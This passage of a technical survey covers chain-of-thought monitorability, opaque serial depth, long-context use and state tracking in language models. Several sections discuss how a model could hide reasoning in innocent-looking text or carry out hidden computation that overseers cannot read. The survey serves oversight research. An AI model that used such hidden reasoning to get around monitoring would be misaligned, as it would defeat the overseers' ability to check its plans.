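The theorem would still hold if, instead of writing "D B E A C", the model used a private code with a different arbitrary word for each of the 120 possible rows.

The model's original training on human text is still the reason to expect ordinary language, because it gives the model what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a natural-language prior. Reinforcement learning weakens this reason, since it also rewards traces for being useful to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still much weaker than the pressure from the original training, and the paraphrasing experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports this view for mathematics. They also expect that a developer who deliberately trained a model to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text would eventually succeed. The fourth premise therefore depends on how developers have trained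 their models, and they have to check it again as training changes.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can carry out without passing through a readable step. It gives a number for a particular model, which the theorems do not.

They start from the depth of a network. Let $f_\theta$ be the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, and $S$ the number of its weights. Then

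$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over all circuits that compute $f_\theta$ with a number of gates polynomial in $S$, and $P$ over the paths through the circuit. Taking the minimum means that inefficient code doesn't count as depth. Without the limit on size, a huge table of ready-made answers would make every function look shallow.

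The next step is to mark which points in the computation people can read. In a standard language model, these are the input tokens and every token that the model writes. For each readable point $u$, let $f^u_\theta$ be the function that computes it from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths:

$$\max_u\,\mathrm{Depth}(f^u_\theta).$$

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the researchers calculate an upper bound from the network as its programmers wrote it:

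1. Start at a readable point and follow the computation backwards.
2. Count 1 for a simple operation on one or two numbers. For a sum of $n$ numbers, count $\log_2 n$, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.
3. At each operation, add its cost to the cost of its deepest input, and stop at the next readable point.
4. Repeat this for every readable point and take the largest total.

Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the products in two rounds (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), which adds 4. Computing the output takes one round of multiplication and two of addition, which adds 3 and brings the total depth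 to 9.

The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest version, with about 1 billion weights, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has depth 169. The other four cover the whole context of $T$ tokens and have depth $151+2\log_2T$ each. Looking up the input token adds 19, the final normalisation 17 and the output 12:

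$$19+22\cdot169+4\,(151+2\log_2T)+17+12=4370+8\log_2T.$$

At the full context of 32,768 tokens, $\log_2T$ is 15 and the bound is 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370+8\log_2T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036+10\log_2T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482+16\log_2T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322+20\log_2T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context raises the smallest model's bound by only 8 steps. If that model writes a thousand tokens, it can carry out well over four million steps in sequence, but it has to produce a readable token at least every 4,490 steps.

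### How other designs change the depth

With $L$ layers, activations of width $D$ and $T$ tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive these growth rates, leaving out constant factors:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning for $T_{cot}$ steps | $L\,T_{cot}(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Persistent memory that nobody can read | No bound in $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

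A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an opaque path can go through $L$ layers and across $T$ tokens, for a total length of $L+T$. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of writing a token. Each step goes through all the layers again, so a thousand steps give a thousand times the depth of one pass.

The last row describes an agent that stores activations and reads them back in later sessions. Each call to the model has depth $d$ and can read the vector stored by the previous call, compute further and write a new one. After $k$ calls, the stored vector can be the result of $k\cdot d$ steps that nobody could read. The layers, width and context length determine $d$, but they don't limit $k$, because the memory outlasts each context. Limiting the number of calls or writes would bound the total, but Brown-Cohen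 and colleagues expect that bound to be too high to give any assurance. If the agent stores notes in readable text instead, every note ends the opaque path, so its depth stays at $d$ regardless of the number of sessions.

Some recurrent designs are less deep than they look. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, has an equivalent parallel form whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Because depth is a property of the function rather than of how a server runs it, they class Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

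### Which steps count as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge having no precise definition. They suggest testing whether people can use a point's contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or judging readability from how developers trained the model.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, want a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. On their rule, a point is readable if it meets three conditions:

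- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, in its original training.
- Its possible outputs are still the tokens from that training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of another network's activations.

They add that training must not send gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights, from later computations back through that point. Otherwise, training could gradually turn the contents there into a private code.

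This rule is stricter than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' approach in some cases and more lenient in others:

| Step between forward passes | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trace that heavy reinforcement learning has garbled | May stop being readable | Readable |
| Weighted mixture of several tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Activations as "thoughts" | Depends on training | Not readable |

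Sheffield and colleagues count even a garbled trace as readable because nobody can tell in advance how garbled a trace will become, and because requiring clean English might push developers to train traces to look clean. A low depth on their measure therefore shows that the reasoning has to pass through tokens, but developers still need to check whether people can understand those tokens.

They also allow more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so depth figures are comparable only under the same counting rules.

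### DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) found that a single judgement about readability can change the result by a factor of more than 25 for DiffusionGemma, a model from Google. The model fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the tokens it predicts as likely there.

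The corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a depth of at most 21,235. The bound for DiffusionGemma is 23,571, or 1.1 times the standard model's, if people can read the vectors passed between revisions, but it rises to 608,016, or 28.6 times the standard model's, if they can't, because all 48 revisions then form one opaque path. The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

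Engels and colleagues tested which figure is more appropriate by restricting each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then looked at the remaining tokens in replies to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text. The vectors seem to contain mostly guesses about that text.

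That is good evidence for the lower figure, but the restricted vectors still carried the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which could also hold information. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, DiffusionGemma belongs in the high-depth group regardless of these results, because the vectors are not tokens from the original training.

The final text can also omit a step the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In one successful run, the model first put a 3 in the block, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". An overseer could see this step in the revisions but not in the finished answer. On a set of monitoring tests, the model's full responses were still about as informative as those of Gemma 4. That may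 be partly because long responses run over many blocks, which the model writes one after another like an ordinary trace.

### Why depth does not measure ability

Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but its calculation ignores the model's weights, which determine how much of that length the model uses. Gemma 3 1B with random weights would have the same bound of 4,490 as the trained model, although it could not reason. Developers can also train a model to do in one forward pass several steps that it used to write out in its chain of thought. The model can then do more reasoning without writing it down, but its opaque serial depth stays the same.

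Some of the depth that Sheffield and colleagues measure does not contribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, runs two long normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers. Each routine adds about 100 to the measured depth, for a total of about 12,200. But a routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, another open model, whose extra depth comes from a recurrent form of attention.

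Even comparisons within one family can mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a depth bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B using the same automatic calculator, but it also had 28 layers instead of 48 and a much shorter context. In Engels and colleagues' figures for Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts model has the higher bound, at 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the larger ordinary model.

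Depth also does not convert into steps of human reasoning. Adding up 1,152 numbers counts as 11 sequential operations, and nobody knows how many such operations it takes to think of a way around a security check. An overseer therefore cannot use a bound of 4,490 to work out which plans a model could make without writing. Researchers have to test what the model can do when it must answer at once, and the results depend on how hard they try to bring out its abilities.

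Depth is more useful for comparing designs before anyone trains them. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model that reasons in written text scored above 17,000 on their measure, and they estimate that further scaling of standard transformers would raise depth by about 22% a year. A thousand steps of latent reasoning would multiply depth by a thousand at once.

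## How much text a model can hold and use

For long reasoning, the text a model needs must fit in its context window, and the model must be able to use it. Whether the text fits is easy to check. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. But a model that accepts a million tokens may still overlook a relevant sentence, or find all the relevant sentences and fail to combine them.

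In the shop example, the window has to hold the note that refunds use the cart total, and the agent has to find it, perhaps hundreds of calls later. If refunds depend on ten functions in different files, the agent also has to work out how those functions affect one another. Holding the note, finding it and working out how the functions interact can each fail at a different length of text.

### Effective context length

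To put a number on effective context length, a tester picks a task and a lowest acceptable accuracy $\tau$, then measures the accuracy $A(\ell)$ at increasing lengths $\ell$:

$$L_{\text{eff}}(\text{task},\tau)=\max\{L:\ A(\ell)\ge\tau\ \text{for every tested length}\ \ell\le L\}.$$

The result depends heavily on both choices. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two tasks. In NoLiMa, the model must answer a question about one fact hidden in a long text, and the question is worded differently from the fact. In QA-1, the model must answer a question using several documents in its context, one of which contains the answer.

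| Task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | not tested |
| QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% |

If the model must keep at least 80% of the accuracy it has at 4K, its effective length is 8K on NoLiMa and at least 64K on QA-1. At a 90% threshold, the figures drop to 4K and 16K. A claim that a model "works up to 64K" therefore means little without the task and the threshold.

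### What long text costs

Full attention compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, so a text of $T$ tokens needs $T(T+1)/2$ comparisons in every attention head of every layer. The finished shop job, at 5,280 tokens, needs about 14 million. A text of a million tokens is 189 times as long but needs 500 billion comparisons, about 36,000 times as many. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation for every token, so attention is a small part of the total computation for a short text and most of it for a very long one. DeepSeek (2026), in its report on the open model DeepSeek-V4, calls this quadratic growth a "prohibitive bottleneck" for very long contexts and reasoning.

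Long texts also take up memory, because the key-value cache grows with every token. Its size in bytes is

$$M=T\cdot L\cdot H\cdot(d_k+d_v)\cdot b,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of separate keys and values that each layer stores per token, $d_k$ and $d_v$ the number of entries in a key and a value, and $b$ the bytes per entry.

GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 64 attention heads with 256 entries in each key and each value, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The cloud company Vultr lists 78 layers for GLM-5.3, which improves on GLM-5.2 through further training. At two bytes per entry, storing all the keys and values would take $78\cdot64\cdot512\cdot2$ bytes, or 5.1 megabytes, per token.

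GLM-5.2 avoids this by storing a compressed version. For each token, a layer keeps 512 numbers from which all its heads can compute their keys and values, and another 64 for the token's position. If all 78 layers do this, a token takes $78\cdot576\cdot2$ bytes, or about 90 kilobytes.

| Cache | Per token | Shop job (5,280 tokens) | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, if it stored full keys and values | 5.1 MB | 27 GB | 5,112 GB |
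| GLM-5.2, compressed | 90 KB | 0.47 GB | 90 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 4.7 MB | 0.89 GB |

The last row comes from DeepSeek's (2026) report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and leaves out a fixed-size store for the most recent tokens. DeepSeek shrank several factors in the formula. Neighboring tokens share an entry, several layers share entries, and each number takes four bits. The cache per token is 437 times smaller than in the company's first model, which would have needed about 389 GB for a million tokens.

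One of DeepSeek's savings slightly weakens the link between the text and the model's state. When a conversation resumes, the server can rebuild part of the cache by processing only a short stretch of recent text, so the new activations approximate the old ones. DeepSeek found that this hardly affected performance. The server could still rebuild the old activations exactly with more computation.

A longer history also makes each call cost more, because the harness sends the whole history again every time. Suppose an agent starts with 3,030 tokens, like the one in the shop example, but adds 5,000 per call. A million-token window has room for 199 calls, which send about 99 million tokens of input in total. At the $8 per million that Artificial Analysis lists for Fable 5.2, that would cost about $790. With the listed 98% discount for cached input, it would cost about $24.

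### Attention that reads less

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates every earlier token, and full attention then uses only the $k$ with the highest ratings. If $k$ is 2,000, a million-token text needs at most 2 billion full comparisons per head instead of 500 billion. The indexer still rates every pair, so its computation grows with the square of the length, although each rating takes little computation. GLM-5.2 uses one indexer for every four sparse layers, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens.

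DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of neighboring tokens, then selects among the merged entries. With a million tokens in the context, its larger version needs 27% as much computation per new token as the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much cache. For V4.1-Flash, computation per new token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

These methods no longer guarantee that every earlier token can directly affect the next one. If the indexer in some layer ranks the note about refunds too low, that layer cannot use the note, although it is still in the context. A merged entry may also lose detail, such as the exact digits of an order number. The loss does not show up clearly in benchmark results, though. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens.

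Linear attention goes further and stores no separate entry for each token. In its basic form, each head keeps one table of numbers, $S_t$, and adds every new key and value to it:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t.$$

The table stays the same size however long the text is, so total computation grows in proportion to length and memory does not grow. But when two keys are similar, a query for one also returns part of the value stored under the other. Keys made of 128 numbers can point in at most 128 fully independent directions, so the table cannot keep a thousand facts completely separate.

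Developers therefore combine linear attention with other kinds. Raschka reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers with a refined form of linear attention and 24 with sparse attention. Kimi-K3 has the same 69 linear layers, so this more efficient way to hold text also adds to the opaque serial depth.

### Position and wording

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the gap between how much text a model accepts and how much it can use widely known. In one test, models answered questions using a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the position of that document varied. In another, they looked up the value of one key in a long list of keys and values. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end of the context and lowest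 when it was in the middle. No model did equally well at all positions.

That pattern is bad for agents because most of their own notes are in the middle of the context, between the instructions and the latest tool output. Ordinary training to predict the next word may be partly responsible. *Lost in the Middle* cites an earlier finding that a longer context improves the prediction of only a few tokens, so a model gets little practice in using distant text.

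Early tests also made the search too easy because the question often shared words with the sentence that answered it. Modarressi and colleagues designed NoLiMa in 2025 to remove this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the wording doesn't connect the question to the sentence.

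Small models still do badly at this. In the 2026 figures, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4K tokens to 17.2% at 32K, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The best of the compared remedies, which adjusts the model's position information to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 56.5% at 4K and 29.1% at 32K. Position is therefore part of the problem, but even with this remedy the model lost almost half its accuracy between 4K and 32K.

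The attention formula suggests why weak matches suffer most from length. Suppose one token matches the query with a score of $s$ and all the other tokens have a score of 0. The matching token then receives a share of

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+T-1}$$

of the attention. A question that repeats the words of the answer might produce a score of 10, and one that only hints at it a score of 7.

| Tokens in the context | Share with score 10 | Share with score 7 |
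|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 52% |
| 32,000 | 41% | 3.3% |
| 1 million | 2.2% | 0.1% |

This calculation shows that the match's score has to rise with the length of the text for the match to keep its share of attention. It does not predict the length at which any particular model fails, because real models have many heads and layers and can learn much larger scores.

### Distractors

A distractor is a passage that resembles the answer but is wrong. By the same formula, one distractor token with a score of 9 receives as much attention as about 8,100 unrelated tokens with a score of 0 each.

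In experiments, the kind of text matters as well as the amount. *UNREAL* (2026) added passages to NoLiMa questions, either chosen at random or picked by a search system as relevant to the question, and always kept the passage with the answer in the context. The relevant passages lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as more passages were added. This is a problem for agents, whose searches mostly return text related to the question. On another set of tests, models did better with a selection of passages than with the full context, for every size of selection tried.

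In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It found that the models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. One task was to copy out a text, according to a summary in ZenML's *Context Rot*. Results also depended on how similar the question and answer were, whether the input contained distractors, and how the surrounding text was structured.

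A wrong answer on such a test does not show whether the model missed the fact or misused it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that longer input makes models perform worse even when they find everything they need. A version of NoLiMa in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) can help show which error occurred, because it requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. In some of its texts, which run up to a million characters, a second hidden sentence contradicts common knowledge, so a model that relies on what it learned in training will answer incorrectly.

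### Frontier models in late 2026

The best models have largely overcome the older difficulty with finding stated text. A common test is MRCR with eight "needles". A long conversation contains eight requests for the same kind of text, such as a poem on one topic, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The figures for the first three models come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a compilation from March, and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

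| Model | Length tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512K to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512K to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512K to 1 million | 96.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 256K to 512K | 100.0% |

In March, models that all accepted a million tokens differed by a factor of three in how well they could search them. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra's scores left little room for improvement. Its perfect score between 256K and 512K tokens means that it could tell the right reply from seven similar ones wherever the reply appeared in the text. The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

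The final question in this test repeats the wording of the original request, so the model does not have to make a connection like the one between the opera house and Dresden. The NoLiMa figures for small models cannot show how well GPT-6 Astra would make such connections.

Reasoning over a full window is harder than finding text in it. GraphWalks tests this reasoning by filling the context with a list of links between points. In one task, the model lists every point that links directly to a given point. In the other, called breadth-first search, it follows links outward from a given point for several steps, so each step depends on the one before. The F1 score is 100 if the model names all the right points and no wrong ones.

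Agentpedia quotes results from the system card, or safety and capability report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On breadth-first search, the model's score fell from 91.1 with 256K tokens to 79.4 with a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links with a million tokens, so it could still find individual links in a full window but made more mistakes when it had to chain them together. With a threshold of 90, its effective length on the search task is at least 256K tokens but less than a million.

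Developers have also begun to test long context with realistic work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes long-context results on ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database system SQLite. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests on 166 such tasks, and some of its runs filled the million-token window. This is good evidence that agents can do useful work with very long contexts. But Anthropic does not break the score down by context length, so the result cannot show where accuracy begins to fall.

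### What fits in an agent's window

The table shows how much agent work fits in three of these lengths after 3,030 tokens are set aside for instructions and the user's request, as in the shop example. A step in that job added 450 tokens on average, and the cart file took 900. The larger tool output of 5,000 tokens could be a long error listing or a web page.

| | 8K tokens | 256K tokens | 1 million tokens |
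|---|---|---|---|
| Result at this length | Qwen2.5-7B keeps 80% of its 4K accuracy on NoLiMa | Mythos 5 scores above 90 on breadth-first search | GPT-6 Astra scores above 95% on MRCR |
| Small steps (450 tokens) | 11 | 562 | 2,215 |
| Files (900 tokens) | 5 | 281 | 1,107 |
| Large tool outputs (5,000 tokens) | 0 | 50 | 199 |
| Time to write this much text | 78 seconds | 41 minutes | 2.7 hours |

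An agent built on a frontier model can thus look up an exact error message from about 200 large tool outputs ago. If it has to follow a chain of dependencies through those outputs, the GraphWalks results suggest it will make more mistakes beyond about 50 outputs. These figures are rough, because following links in an artificial list differs from understanding a program, and some errors occur even in short contexts.

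The last row assumes 103 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.2. Hours are a poor measure of how full a window is, because an agent that waits all night for an experiment adds almost nothing to its context, while a command that prints a large file can add thousands of tokens in a second. Anthropic states that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its results by using its own notes. That is more text than its window holds, so the agent must drop some of its earlier context or replace it with something shorter.

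## Interference and state tracking: limits that a larger window does not remove

Some failures happen while the window is still almost empty. Suppose the shop's agent keeps this log of mugs and plates:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mug price: 12 |
| 2 | Plate price: 8 |
| 3 | Mugs in stock: 40 |
| 4 | Mug price: 14 |
| 5 | Mugs sold: 6 |
| 6 | Plate price: 9 |
| 7 | Mug price: 11 |
| 8 | Mugs delivered: 10 |
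| 9 | Mugs sold: 3 |

The current mug price is 11. Finding it requires updating, or replacing an old value with a new one. If the agent answers 12 or 14 because lines 1 and 4 look almost the same as line 7, that is interference, in which similar earlier items compete with the one it needs. No line contains the answer to the stock question, so the agent has to compute 40 − 6 + 10 − 3 = 41. This is state tracking, working out the present state from a starting point and a series of changes. The log takes fewer than a hundred tokens, so a larger window would not help with either question.

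### Hundreds of old values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested updating with much longer lists. They used up to 46 keys, named after categories such as "visual art" and "landform". They gave each key between 3 and 400 values in turn and mixed the updates for different keys together. The model then had to report the latest value of every key, a task the prompt stated plainly. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion weights and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from before May 2025.

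Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly with the number $n$ of values per key:

$$A(n)\approx a-b\log_2 n.$$

Each doubling of $n$ therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, $b$. A model that scores 95% with 3 values and loses 12 points per doubling would score 11% with 384. In the experiment, medium-sized and large models started at 100%. With 400 values per key, the large ones were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to 0%. Most wrong answers were old values of the right key. Interference hurt accuracy less in larger models, but context window size made no significant difference.

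In these tests the text grew along with the number of old values, so length could have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore ran another test with a fixed text, in which each of the 46 keys had 125 or 350 values, and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys and less than 5% right with all 46, so accuracy can fall sharply without any added text. But the number of old values per key also stayed the same, so this test shows the effect of tracking many keys at once and does not separate the effect of old values from that of length.

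Telling the models to forget earlier values hardly helped. With 100 values per key, the gain was under 10 points, and errors clustered around the instruction's position. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange, in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values per key as it had on 30 to 45 without it.

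### Why old values keep competing

A standard transformer does not change its cached entries when it reads later text, so after reading "Mug price: 14", it cannot mark the earlier "Mug price: 12" as outdated. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes interference to this design, in which every cached entry takes part in every attention computation and nothing selectively suppresses the old ones.

That is a little too strong, since a query can favor recent entries and give the others very little weight. But many small weights add up, just as they do for unrelated text in a long context. Suppose the latest price of an item scores 5 points higher than each older price. The latest price then gets 99% of the attention that goes to these prices if there are 3 of them, 75% if there are 50 and 27% if there are 400. In this simplified case, the preference for the latest price is correct but becomes too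 weak as older prices accumulate.

### The first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the experiment with 39 models and asked for the first value of each key as well as the latest. With 3 values per key, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better on the first value. This is a problem for agents, which usually need to know the current state.

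Chattaraj and Raj score each model by averaging its accuracy over all list lengths, on a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 91% of the maximum score for latest values and 95% for first values. OpenAI's o1 reached 12% for latest values and 99% for first values, so the weakness is not equally severe in all transformers. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning models are better suited to recalling history than to tracking changes.

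The o1 result probably has another cause. Its score, 22.0 out of about 188, is what a model gets if it answers perfectly with 3 values and scores zero with 10 or more. It seems unlikely that o1 lost track so suddenly when it could still recall every first value from lists of 300. Its responses may have ended before the answer, as Wang and Sun found with some reasoning models. It is also odd that GPT-3.5-turbo appears among the models with complete results, since it accepts only about 16,000 tokens and the longest lists contain 13,800 pairs. These problems make the scores of single models less credible than the general pattern.

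More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty, so an overseer who finds the right price in an agent's log cannot assume that the agent used it. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly at picking one reply from eight similar ones, which suggests that newer models cope well with a few competing items but does not show that they can cope with 300.

### Is this like human working memory?

Researchers first borrowed the n-back task, a standard psychology test in which a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter $n$ places earlier. Gong, Wan and Wang gave the task to ChatGPT and reported in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2024) that its limit resembled that of people. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, cite newer work in which language models match or exceed human norms on tests of memory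 span.

Wang and Sun also see a parallel with human memory. When they lengthened each value from one word to ten, every model's accuracy fell below 40%, and people also find long words harder to remember than short ones. However, in the older experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's accuracy levels off as outdated values accumulate, and people can forget on request. Chattaraj and Raj add that in comparable human experiments, new material usually disrupts old memories more than old material disrupts new memories.

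The conditions also differ, because a person in a memory test can no longer see the earlier items, while the model's whole list stays in its context, as Hou and colleagues point out about their own test. The model's error is closer to misreading a long table than to forgetting it. "Working memory" is a reasonable name for what the text does for an agent, but a score on one of these tests doesn't measure how many items a model can hold.

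### Following changes without writing them down

Hou and colleagues tested state tracking with short stories about points. For example, Leo and Carol each have 15 points. Carol gives Leo 2, then Leo loses 2 and then 3, so he ends with 12. The 18 models, none in a reasoning mode, had to answer with a single number and could write at most 16 tokens.

The models got 84.9% of sums with one change right, but only 31.7% of stories with three to seven changes. With 50 or more changes, no model got more than 10% right. GPT-5.2 did best, answering 56 of the 60 shorter stories correctly but 21 of 140 longer ones. When the models were asked to write out their steps and allowed 512 tokens, their overall score on the shorter stories rose to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models got all 60 right.

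Format accounts for part of this gap. For example, the token limit cut off all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to the longer stories, so its score of zero there does not measure its arithmetic. With 100 changes, though, 326 of the 360 answers were a single wrong number in the requested form.

The order of the changes does not affect the total, so this task has a parallel shortcut, unlike tracking the five cups. Under the theorems, a transformer could add up a long list in one pass. Trained models fail on much shorter lists than the theorems require, and writing down the steps helps them even when it is not necessary in theory.

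### Small errors over many steps

Written steps can still contain mistakes. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects an error, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

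$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | about 6,900 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while it continues on long tasks, which is the illusion the title refers to.

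Sinha and colleagues tested state tracking by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. The model received words and had to keep a running total of their numbers. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −4, the totals are 17 and then 13. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

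Reasoning made a large difference. The researchers looked for the longest list of words a model could add up in one response with at least 80% accuracy. Large models without written reasoning managed no more than about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it must have made about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

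### When a model's own mistakes are in the context

The errors were not independent. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then checked whether it handled the 100th turn correctly. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, so an early error did not automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

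More errors in the history still led to more new errors. When the history had no errors, larger models handled its length better, and models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100. But even these got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict likely text, since another wrong total is a likely continuation after a series of wrong totals.

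Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers, and the chat format had removed the earlier reasoning. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not fix the problem. The Qwen3 result fits the file-lock task, where fresh reasoning corrected outdated notes.

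Deleting old turns also helped Gemma 3 12B keep a running total, but that task is an easy case for deletion because each step needs only the last total and the new number. An agent that deletes old turns in a real job may lose facts it needs later.

To see whether the same thing happens in agents, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on web shopping and 48% on household tasks looked similar. For example, an agent kept rewording a search that had already failed. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, since an agent may also repeat itself because it has no better idea.

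### The deterministic horizon

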